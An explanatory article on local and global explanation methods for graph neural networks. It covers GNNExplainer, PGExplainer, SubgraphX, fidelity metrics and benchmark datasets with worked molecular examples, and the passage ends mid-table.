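# Global and local explanations of graph neural networks, and explanation by prototype

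## Graph neural networks and what there is to explain

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some of them. A molecule, for example, is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds, and a social network is a graph of people and friendships. GNNs are used in drug design, recommendation and fraud detection, but as with other neural networks, their predictions come without reasons. Researchers have proposed many ways to explain them. A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, usually by marking the nodes and edges that mattered to that prediction. A global explanation accounts for how a trained network behaves across inputs. It may be a rule, an interpretation of the network's parameters, or a set of prototypes, which are graphs that represent a class.

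### From atoms to a class score

Each node has a list of numbers called its features, which for an atom usually encode the element. The network takes a graph of n nodes with d features each as an n × d table of features and an n × n adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The two usual tasks are graph classification and node classification. In graph classification, the network assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations). In node classification, it labels individual nodes, for instance with the subject of each paper in a citation network.

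Nearly all GNNs compute by message passing, which Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, breaks into three steps. The network forms a message from each neighbour of a node, combines those messages, and updates the node's own numbers with the result. One common version is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_v^{(l)} + W_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of numbers for node v after l rounds (at l = 0, its features), and N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold learned weights, the same for every node, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $h_v$ is the node's embedding.

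An example is a fragment of four atoms in which a carbon is bonded to a nitrogen, and the nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens. The nitrogen and its two oxygens form a nitro group, NO₂. Each atom has two features, "is nitrogen" and "is oxygen", and both weight matrices are the identity, so each round adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own. No number goes negative, so ReLU changes nothing.

| Atom | Features | After round 1 | After round 2 |
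|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Nitrogen | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |

In round 1, the nitrogen's vector (1, 0) is added to (0, 0) from the carbon and (0, 1) from each of the two oxygens, giving (1, 2). After this round, the carbon's vector reflects only the nitrogen. After round 2, it also reflects the oxygens, which are two bonds away. In general, k rounds carry information across at most k edges.

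To classify the whole graph, the network combines the four node embeddings into one vector by taking their sum, mean or maximum, a step called pooling. Here the sum is (10, 12), which serves as the graph's embedding. A last layer turns this embedding into a score. With weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and an offset of −2.4, the score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 − 2.4 = 1.0, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.73 that the molecule is mutagenic. A real network uses longer vectors and learns its weights from labelled examples, but it follows the same steps.

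Architectures differ mainly in how they combine messages, and this difference affects how one can test an explanation. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up, as above. A graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message according to how many neighbours the two nodes have, and a graph attention network computes a separate weight for each message from the embeddings of the two nodes.

### Why graphs are harder to explain than images

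The two standard ways to explain an image classifier are to compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, or to adjust the pixels gradually until the score peaks. Both need inputs that vary smoothly, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, which introduced the first general-purpose explainer for GNNs, point out that gradients on an adjacency matrix can be very large but only over very small intervals. A soft mask restores the smoothness by giving every edge a weight between 0 and 1. However, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that the masked object is no longer a proper graph, and that the fractional weights may themselves introduce new evidence.

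Graphs also differ in size, and a molecule, unlike a photograph, cannot be rescaled to a standard format. Their nodes have no fixed order either. One can list the four atoms above in 24 ways, and the network must return the same score for all of them, which is why it sums or averages. The top-left pixel of one image has a counterpart in the next image, but the seventh atom of one molecule has no counterpart in another, so anyone summarising explanations over many graphs must first match up their parts. Ying and colleagues observe that this is close to finding the graphs' largest common subgraph, an NP-hard problem, for which no fast general method is known.

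There are also many candidate explanations to search, because an explanation is usually a subgraph and a graph with m edges has 2^m subsets of edges. The molecules in one common test set average about 31 bonds, and a molecule of that size has over two billion subsets. Scoring the edges one at a time avoids the search but misses joint effects. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path closes a cycle with it.

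Explanations of graphs are also harder to check by eye. Anyone can see whether highlighted pixels cover a dog, but far fewer people can judge whether a highlighted ring of carbon atoms is a sensible reason to call a compound toxic. In chemistry and biology, even experts may not know the true reason.

### When an explanation is made, and how much it covers

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained network, while a self-explaining network has the explanation built in. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual self-explaining design, in which one module selects a subgraph, a second module predicts the label from that subgraph, and the two are trained together. A post-hoc method may extract features that merely correlate with the task, while a self-explaining network often loses some accuracy.

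Whether an explanation covers one prediction or a whole class is a separate question from whether it is post hoc or built in, though papers tend to conflate the two. GNNExplainer is post hoc and explains one prediction at a time. XGNN, the only model-level method that Yuan and colleagues could find in 2020, is also post hoc, but it generates graphs that a trained network assigns strongly to a class, without reference to a particular input. GraphOracle, a classifier that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, has built-in explanations. It is trained together with a table of weights that links subgraphs to classes, so the explanation covers a whole class. ProtGNN, which classifies a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes, is also built in, but whether its prototypes explain a class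 is disputed.

The word "global" adds to the confusion. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) say their method, PGExplainer, gives a "global view" because they train one explainer on a network's predictions for many graphs. The training is global in that sense, but each explanation is still local, because it is a set of edge weights for one molecule.

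### The test datasets and their right answers

Few people can judge an explanation of a molecule by eye, so researchers prefer datasets where they know, or think they know, which part of the graph determines the label. Three such datasets recur in this literature.

MUTAG has 188 molecules and Mutagenicity has 4,337. In both, the label records whether the compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The names are easy to confuse because Ying and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Kakkad and colleagues all called the set of 4,337 "MUTAG". *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls it Mutagenicity in the text and MUTAG in a table. The number of molecules is the safest guide to which set a paper used.

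The correct explanations for Mutagenicity are based on chemistry. Luo and colleagues treat the nitro group and the amino group, NH₂, as the motifs that make a molecule mutagenic. They name no motif for the harmless molecules, so they score explanations only on the mutagenic ones. The choice of motifs is partly a convention. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when GNNExplainer picked out a carbon ring along with the chemical groups. A year later, Luo and colleagues criticised GNNExplainer for the same behaviour, because carbon rings occur in both classes and so don't distinguish them. The case for the nitro group is even weaker in MUTAG, because that dataset is a series of nitro compounds, and a group that occurs in both classes cannot by itself determine the label.

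BA-2Motifs is a synthetic dataset that Luo and colleagues built so that the correct answer would be indisputable. Each graph starts from a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph grown by joining new nodes preferentially to nodes that already have many links. Half of the graphs then receive a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof) and the other half a five-node cycle, and the type of motif is the label. The set has 1,000 graphs, 500 per class, with an average of 25 nodes each, although the paper that introduced it gives the total as 800 in the text and 1,000 in a table. All nodes have the same features, so a network can use only the structure. The task is easy, and a three-layer GIN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies every test graph correctly.

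The ground truth here is the set of edges in the motif that people used to make the data, but a network may get every label right by some other rule. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a network could separate the classes by responding only to that edge or to the triangle it creates. An explanation that showed only the triangle would then be faithful to the network but would score lower against the ground truth because it omits the motif's other edges. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues call such motifs reasonable approximations of the true explanation.

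### Fidelity and sparsity

Most real data have no agreed motif at all, so researchers test an explanation against the network itself. They delete the part of the graph that the explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction collapses, then keep only that part and see whether the prediction survives. Write $f(G)_y$ for the probability that the network gives to class y on graph G, where y is the class it originally predicted, and S for the explanation. Over N graphs, the definitions in Yuan and colleagues are

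$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\Big)$$

where |S| and |G| count edges (or nodes, if the explanation consists of nodes). A good explanation has high Fidelity+, low Fidelity− and high sparsity. There is also a version of each fidelity score that counts changed predictions instead of lost probability, and some papers, Kakkad and colleagues' survey among them, write plain "fidelity" for what is here Fidelity−.

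Suppose an explainer marks the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the four-atom molecule. If we delete those bonds but keep the atoms and run the same two rounds again, the pooled vector falls from (10, 12) to (4, 2), the score falls to −1.6, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.17, so Fidelity+ is 0.56. If we keep only those two bonds, the pooled vector is (7, 10) and the probability is 0.57, so Fidelity− is 0.16. The explanation uses two of the three bonds, so its sparsity is 0.33.

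| Bonds in the explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| The carbon–nitrogen bond | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds score better than the carbon–nitrogen bond on both fidelity measures, as one would hope. But the whole molecule scores better than either, even though it explains nothing. Because fidelity doesn't account for the size of an explanation, Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods only at equal sparsity. Recent work such as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still does this.

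Even at equal sparsity, a raw fidelity score means little without a baseline. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on BA-2Motifs, at a sparsity of 0.7, marking parts of the graph at random gave a Fidelity+ of 0.49, and GNNExplainer scored 0.50. Some of the random score reflects real damage to the motif, since removing a random 30 per cent of the graph will usually remove part of it.

### What deletion does to the input

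The rest may have nothing to do with the motif. Deleting its two bonds turns the example molecule into a carbon–nitrogen pair and two loose oxygen atoms, which no training set of real molecules contains. A network that is accurate on ordinary molecules may therefore be unreliable on this one. The probability may drop because the deletion removed the evidence, or because the input is now out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the network learned from, and Fidelity+ doesn't separate the two causes. Fidelity− has the same problem because it tests the motif on its own. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that a nitro group alone has two edges, far fewer than any whole molecule. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) argue in *GInX-Eval* that the risk is greater for graphs than for images because graphs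 are discrete.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether fidelity scores get worse as an explanation does. They started from the ground-truth motif and degraded it in steps, dropping some of its edges and adding edges from elsewhere in the graph. A perfect Fidelity+ would have a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of degradation. For a GCN, the correlation was −0.92 on BA-2Motifs, but only −0.19 on mutagenic molecules and +0.23, the wrong sign, on a node-classification task with cycles planted in a tree. For a GIN on the same molecules it was −1.00, so the reliability of Fidelity+ depends on the network as well as the data.

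Their remedy is to remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, rather than removing them all, and to keep each edge outside it with a probability of 0.9, rather than deleting them all, then average over many draws. The altered graphs stay close to real ones, and the correlations were at or near their ideal values in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. However, this test judges fidelity by distance from the motif, which measures agreement with the rule behind the data. Fidelity is supposed to measure agreement with the network, and the two coincide only if the network learned the rule. GInX-Eval instead retrains the network on the cut-down graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the scores then describe the retrained network rather than the one that needed explaining.

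Removing an edge is also ambiguous. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting the edge from the graph, after which the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, from silencing the message along the edge while leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. The choice makes no difference in the worked example, because that network only adds up the neighbours' messages. If it averaged them instead, the results would differ. The nitrogen has three neighbours, so deleting its two bonds to oxygen would give the carbon's message full weight, whereas silencing the two oxygen messages would leave the carbon's message with a weight of one third.

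Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges by importance under each kind of removal, deletion and silencing, and then scored both rankings under each kind. For GINs, the two kinds gave the same outputs, as they must mathematically. Among 11 combinations of dataset and network that used GCNs or attention, how the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal used for scoring in 10, and in nine of those each ranking did better under the kind used to build it. Both kinds have the out-of-distribution problem, since deletion can leave chemically implausible molecules and silencing can produce internal calculations that never occurred in training.

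## Local explanations: which part of this graph produced this prediction

A local explanation identifies the nodes, edges or features of one input graph that account for a trained network's output. It is usually a mask, a list with one number per edge or per node. A hard mask contains only 0s and 1s, while a soft mask needs a cut-off to turn it into a subgraph. The definition doesn't depend on the true label, so if a network wrongly classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic, a good local explanation shows what in the molecule led to that prediction.

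In node classification, the explanation must lie within k edges of the node being classified, where k is the number of rounds of message passing. In graph classification, it can lie anywhere in the graph.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for the small subgraph S that tells us most about the prediction. Ying and colleagues measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

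$$\max_{S}\; MI(Y, S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = S)$$

Y is the predicted label and H is entropy, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The network is already trained, so H(Y) is constant, and maximising the mutual information means minimising the second term, the entropy of the network's output when it receives only S. The full version also selects features.

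There are far too many subgraphs to try each one, so GNNExplainer learns a soft mask. It gives each edge an adjustable number $M_{ij}$, converts that number to a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ, and runs the network on the weighted graph A ⊙ σ(M), where A is the adjacency matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights. The mathematical argument for replacing many random subgraphs with one weighted graph requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but say that, in their experience, the method usually finds good masks anyway.

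Entropy has another drawback, which is that it ignores which class the network favours. In the four-atom molecule, where a carbon is bonded to a nitro group, keeping only the carbon–nitrogen bond lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.73 to 0.17. The network is now fairly confident of the opposite answer, and the entropy is 0.45. Keeping only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds gives a probability of 0.57 and an entropy of 0.68. Taken literally, the objective prefers the bond that reverses the prediction. The loss that GNNExplainer minimises in practice avoids this by naming the predicted class y:

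$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

The first term is a cross-entropy that falls only when the probability of y rises. The second is the size penalty, which adds λ for each unit of edge weight. Another term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and a threshold then removes the weak edges.

GNNExplainer learns a mask over the features in a similar way. If masked features were set to zero, one whose value was already near zero would seem unimportant even if it mattered, so Ying and colleagues instead fill in values drawn from other nodes.

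Suppose λ is 0.5 and all three bonds in the molecule start with a weight of 0.5. The probability of "mutagenic" is then 0.30. Raising the weight of either nitrogen–oxygen bond reduces the cross-entropy by 0.83 per unit of weight, which is more than the penalty adds. The rate for the carbon–nitrogen bond is only 0.35, which is less than the penalty adds. The first step therefore strengthens the nitro group's bonds and weakens the other, and later steps continue until only the nitro group is left.

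This result depends on λ. When λ is below about 0.24, keeping every bond gives the lowest loss, and when it is above about 0.74, keeping none does. In their synthetic tests, Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the size of the planted motif, which nobody knows for a real prediction. On real data they set it to 10. The choice of size also has a large effect on scores. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), GNNExplainer's fidelity on MUTAG rises from 0.22 to 0.32 when the size budget increases from 6 to 12.

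### What the highlighted nitro group establishes

The highlighted nitro group is roughly sufficient for this network's prediction on this molecule. Given only those two bonds, the network still predicts "mutagenic", though with less confidence. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the mutual-information objective captures sufficiency. Fidelity+ instead measures necessity, and the nitro group does well on that too. It might not in a molecule with two nitro groups, because either group could be enough without the other.

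The mask does not show that the network treats nitro groups the same way in other molecules, or that no other subgraph would have explained the prediction as well. It also does not show that nitro groups cause mutations, because GNNExplainer examines only the network, not the chemistry.

The original evidence on molecules was also limited. Ying and colleagues show pictures of example explanations for molecules but report no accuracy score for them. Their accuracy scores come from synthetic node-classification tasks, where GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1 per cent on average.

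### PGExplainer: one mask-maker for many graphs

GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every molecule. PGExplainer instead trains a small second network once to produce masks for any graph. For each edge, this network takes the embeddings that the GNN has already computed for the edge's two nodes and outputs a score $\omega_{ij}$. In node classification, it also takes the embedding of the node whose label is being explained, since an edge can matter to one node's label and not to another's.

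During training, PGExplainer turns each score into an edge weight with some added randomness:

$$e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. When the temperature is low, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so the GNN receives nearly a real subgraph, but the formula is still smooth enough for gradient descent. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) notes that these nearly discrete masks reduce the risk that fractional weights introduce new evidence.

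The training loss sums, over all the graphs, the difference between the GNN's output on the full graph and its output on the sampled subgraph. After training, explaining the prediction for a new molecule takes only one pass through the second network. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* reports an AUC up to 24.7 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method on graph classification. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-motif edge, so guessing would give 0.5.

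PGExplainer is a local method because each explanation is a set of weights for one molecule's bonds, although the same paper says that it gives "model-level explanations for each instance". The second network's parameters apply to every graph, but they are no easier to read than the GNN's own.

Sharing those parameters makes the explanations more uniform. In graph classification, an edge's score depends only on the embeddings of its two nodes, so bonds with identical embeddings in two molecules get identical scores, even if the GNN classifies one molecule as mutagenic and the other as harmless. The explainer's design produces this uniformity whether or not the GNN treats the two bonds alike.

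### SubgraphX: searching for whole subgraphs

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer weight individual edges, so the edges kept after thresholding may not form a connected subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which scores connected subgraphs directly. SubgraphX starts with the full graph and prunes it step by step. Each possible sequence of cuts is a branch of a tree, and a Monte Carlo tree search mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far. SubgraphX then returns the best-scoring subgraph below a chosen size.

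The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. In the four-atom molecule, the nitro group is one player and the carbon is the other, and any atom that has not yet joined is deleted. With no atoms, the network's probability of "mutagenic" is 0.08. If the nitro group joins first, it raises the probability to 0.57, a gain of 0.49. If it joins after the carbon, it raises the probability from 0.08 to 0.73, a gain of 0.65. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.57. The carbon adds nothing if it joins first and 0.16 if it joins after the nitro group, so its Shapley value is 0.08.

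A Shapley value thus accounts for parts that work together, which a test of each part alone would miss. But the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of players. SubgraphX keeps the calculation manageable by considering only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit to the input that changes the network's answer. In the four-atom molecule, this edit is removing one nitrogen–oxygen bond, which lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.38. GNNExplainer marks both nitrogen–oxygen bonds because the prediction needs both. CF-GNNExplainer searches for counterfactuals by deleting edges and determines the size of the explanation itself, whereas GNNExplainer needs the user to set it. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes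 tests in which CF-GNNExplainer made the smallest edits of the methods compared on all three datasets. Random deletion flipped the prediction for every node but removed many more edges than necessary. A counterfactual is useful to a person only if the edit is possible, and removing an oxygen bond from a nitro group while leaving the loose oxygen in the graph does not produce a real molecule.

### How the explainers compare

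In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of these methods, testing 12 explainers on eight GNN architectures and six synthetic datasets, four for graph classification and two for node classification. They scored each explanation for plausibility, which is its AUC against the planted motif, and for fidelity. For graph classification, their fidelity score combines the effects of deleting the explanation and of keeping only it, and higher is better.

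In the Grid dataset, the network must detect whether a random graph has a 3 × 3 grid attached. The table gives plausibility, then fidelity, for graphs that contain the grid. Set2Set is a GCN with a more elaborate pooling step.

| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Set2Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.45 / 0.05 |
| PGExplainer | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.64 |

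All three networks were at least 97 per cent accurate, so the large differences between columns do not reflect how well the networks learned the task. GNNExplainer has the highest plausibility of the three on the GCN but falls below chance on the other two networks. Set2Set has the same message-passing layers as the GCN, so a change in pooling alone can make an explainer fail.

For graph classification, SubgraphX had the best average rank across architectures on both measures. GNNExplainer had the best average rank for node classification. These ranks make the explainers look somewhat better than they are, because Longa and colleagues kept only the best-explained class for each pairing of network and explainer, and discarded nearly flat masks, which have almost the same weight everywhere. On a dataset of coloured houses, PGExplainer had the highest single fidelity score, 0.90, but its masks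 for six of the eight architectures were too flat to use.

Another dataset shows why the classes left out of the ranking matter. In Grid-House, positive graphs contain both a grid and a house, and negative graphs contain only one of them. PGExplainer's masks for the GCN had similar plausibility on positive and negative graphs (0.76 and 0.80), but fidelity fell from 0.78 on the positive graphs to 0.12 on the negative ones. The masks on the negative graphs highlighted the motif, but the motif had little to do with the prediction. Longa and colleagues conclude that networks often learn the pattern for one class and give the other label whenever that pattern is missing. They call explanations of such a default class useless and potentially misleading. The same could easily be true of molecules, where a network may predict "harmless" only because it found nothing harmful, which no subgraph can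 show.

Planted motifs can also be a poor standard for judging explanations. In the Stars dataset, the label depends on whether a random graph has one, two, or more than two star-shaped motifs attached. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks the stars alone, every network predicted "more than two", even for a single star. The supposedly correct explanation therefore produces the wrong prediction for two of the three classes. Either the networks were using something besides the stars, or a graph of only stars is too unlike the training data for the prediction to mean much.

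Recent comparisons have not settled which explainer is best, partly because they cover different methods. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests eight explainers on ten tasks, but its selection criteria, which include an explicit open-source licence, rule out PGExplainer and SubgraphX.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained 11,200 models to test whether explanations find the real causes of a label. For each of eight explainers, they extracted the connected subgraph it highlighted most often, then trained new networks to ignore atoms outside that subgraph. If the subgraph is a true cause, the new networks should be more accurate on unfamiliar molecules, such as much heavier ones. On mutagenic molecules, using chemists' annotations as the guide improved accuracy by 2.7 to 10.4 per cent,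 depending on the range of molecular weights used for training. Most explainers also improved accuracy, but by much less, and one, Input×Gradient, reduced it in two of the four ranges.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from this. Zhang and colleagues report the largest of several gains for each range, which makes positive results more likely. They also test a summary of many explanations against chemistry, and an explainer could do badly on that test by faithfully explaining a network that learned the wrong chemistry.

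### Different runs, different explanations

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) examined how much GNNExplainer's explanations depend on incidental choices. They trained GCNs, GINs and graph attention networks to tell Barabási–Albert graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose links are placed between nodes at random. Each node had four features: its degree (number of links), the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number (the highest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k links).

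Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy, but GNNExplainer's feature importance scores changed with the architecture, number of layers, embedding size and random seed. Only the low importance of clustering was stable. Degree often ranked below neighbours' degree and core number, although the authors expected it to dominate because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions.

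The ranking of degree is weak evidence against GNNExplainer. The Barabási–Albert graphs were grown by adding nodes with three links each, so nearly every node has a core number of three. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density, core numbers vary. A network could therefore separate the classes by core number, and an explainer that attributed its predictions to core number would then be correct.

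The effect of the seed is more worrying, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov recognise that it has two possible causes. They changed the classifier's seed, so each run produced a different network. Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, in which case a faithful explainer should produce different explanations. Alternatively, GNNExplainer itself may be unstable.

*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) separates the two by keeping the network fixed and running each explainer on it three times. GNNExplainer was the least stable explainer tested. The Jaccard overlap between its runs (the edges both runs selected, divided by the edges either selected) was about 0.5, so two explanations of ten edges each would share six or seven. At least part of the instability therefore comes from GNNExplainer. But the quality of the explanations hardly changed between runs, which suggests that many predictions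 have several equally good explanations and that GNNExplainer returns one of them more or less by chance.

Small changes to the input can also change the explanation. For gradient-based explanations, *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) proves an upper bound on this change, which is looser for networks with larger weights.

### The uses and the cost of explaining one case

A local explanation suits someone dealing with a single decision. If a bank's network flags a payment as fraudulent, the customer and the investigator need to know what was suspicious about that payment, which a general account of fraud will not show. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) uses GNNExplainer to find the connections and features behind individual predictions. The investigator can check the explanation by removing the highlighted connections and running the network again. GNNExplainer's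 explanations vary so much between runs that it would be wise to generate several before telling the customer anything.

The same method is laborious for someone who wants to know whether the network is sound in general. The Mutagenicity dataset would yield 4,337 masks, which would take 72 hours to read at a minute each. PGExplainer produces the masks faster but doesn't shorten the reading time. The reader would then have to work out what the masks have in common, unless another method combined them into a rule.

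## What a global explanation claims, tested on a known rule

A global explanation is supposed to replace that stack of masks with a single account of the network. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that global interpretability means understanding how a model works "by inspecting the structures and parameters of a complex model". They held that global explanations help people trust a model, while local ones help them trust a prediction.

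Their own survey covers more than this definition allows. Its global methods include permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a test set and measures how much accuracy falls, without using the model's parameters. They also include decision trees that imitate a network, and activation maximisation, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible.

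GNN researchers widened the term further. *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the phrase about structures and parameters but adds the alternative of generating graph patterns that maximise a prediction. Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, leave out the parameters. They define a model-level explanation of a class as a distinctive subgraph that commonly appears in the graphs the network assigns to that class. The network must also assign the subgraph itself to the class.

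### Four kinds of claim

The word "global" now covers at least four things, and they make different claims.

A reading of the parameters is a claim about how the network computes its answers. It might identify a unit that responds to carbon rings and show that the last layer gives this unit a positive weight for "mutagenic". Two networks that make identical predictions can still need different readings.

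A maximising graph, the kind that XGNN generates, supports the much weaker claim that the network gives at least one input a very high score for the class. That input may be useless to a person. For the harmless class in MUTAG, *GIN-Graph* (2025) shows two meaningless graphs with probabilities of nearly 100 per cent. Their embeddings were also very close to the average embedding of the class, so checking for closeness would not have caught them. For two classes, the graphs that *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generated scored a probability of 1 but did not match the motif that defines the class. For one of those classes, tests on similar motifs suggested that the mismatch revealed a fault in the network.

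Explaining a GNN with a set of representative graphs implies coverage, meaning that a few graphs can stand for many. *GnnXemplar* (2025) explains a node's classification by the node's distance to a few selected examples in the GNN's embedding space. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) describes ProtGNN and GCFExplainer as explaining "more global" behaviour. GCFExplainer looks for a small set of graphs that are close counterfactuals to many inputs.

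A rule that reproduces a network's predictions makes the strongest claim about behaviour. It covers every graph in some range, so a single counterexample can refute it. But even a rule that matches every prediction may not describe how the network makes them. In the Grid-House dataset, for example, the rule is that a positive graph contains both a grid and a house. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) points out that the random part of these graphs has no four-node cycles, while a grid has four and a house has one. A network could therefore label every graph correctly by checking for five such cycles, without recognising either motif.

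All four are claims about a network, whereas a description of the dataset stays true whatever the network learned. For example, "most mutagenic molecules in this set contain a nitro group" would be true even if the network had learned nothing. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse when the network is accurate, because the graphs it assigns to a class are then nearly the same as the graphs with that label, so a pattern common in one group is common in the other. In the definition by Chen and colleagues, only the condition that the network assigns the pattern itself to the class really tests the network.

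### BAMultiShapes: a rule with an exception

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, built a dataset that makes these differences visible. BAMultiShapes has 1,000 Barabási–Albert graphs, to which they attached a house, a grid and a wheel (a ring of nodes all joined to a central hub) in various combinations. A graph is positive if it contains exactly two of the three motifs. It is negative if it contains none, one or all three. With H, G and W for the motifs, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

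$$\text{positive} \iff (H \wedge G \wedge \neg W) \vee (H \wedge W \wedge \neg G) \vee (G \wedge W \wedge \neg H)$$

The negated terms are easy to omit. The documentation page for *torch_geometric.datasets.BAMultiShapesDataset*, in the GNN library PyTorch Geometric, gives the positive class as (H ∧ W) ∨ (H ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ G). That formula means "at least two of the three motifs", so it is also true of a graph with all three, which the same page lists as negative.

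The network that Azzolin, Longa and colleagues trained on this dataset made the same mistake. It was a three-layer GCN, and an extended abstract by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues breaks down its accuracy on the training graphs by the motifs they contain:

| Motifs in the graph | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Negative | 100% |
| House only | Negative | 100% |
| Grid only | Negative | 85% |
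| Wheel only | Negative | 100% |
| House and grid | Positive | 100% |
| House and wheel | Positive | 98% |
| Grid and wheel | Positive | 100% |
| All three | Negative | 0% |

The network wrongly classified every three-motif graph as positive. Its overall accuracy was still 94 per cent on the training graphs and 99 per cent on the test graphs. Since the network got all the three-motif graphs wrong, they can make up at most about 6 per cent of the training set, and the test set has none. Their rarity is probably one reason for the failure. Another may be that this network averages its node embeddings. On the Stars dataset, which also requires counting, Longa and colleagues could not get networks that average to reach 95 per cent training accuracy, so they used sums instead.

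The rule "positive means exactly two motifs" is therefore true of the dataset but not of this network, which behaves much more like "at least two". GLGExplainer, which Azzolin, Longa and colleagues used to extract a rule from the network, put the three-motif combination in the positive class. That contradicts the labels but matches the network's behaviour, which is good evidence that the extracted rule describes the network and not just the data.

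### What each explanation would say about a perfect network

Now suppose that another network has learned the rule perfectly, including the exception. An explanation of this network should ideally show that adding a third motif turns a positive graph negative. Most of them would not:

| Explanation | What it would show | Does it show the reversal? |
|---|---|---|
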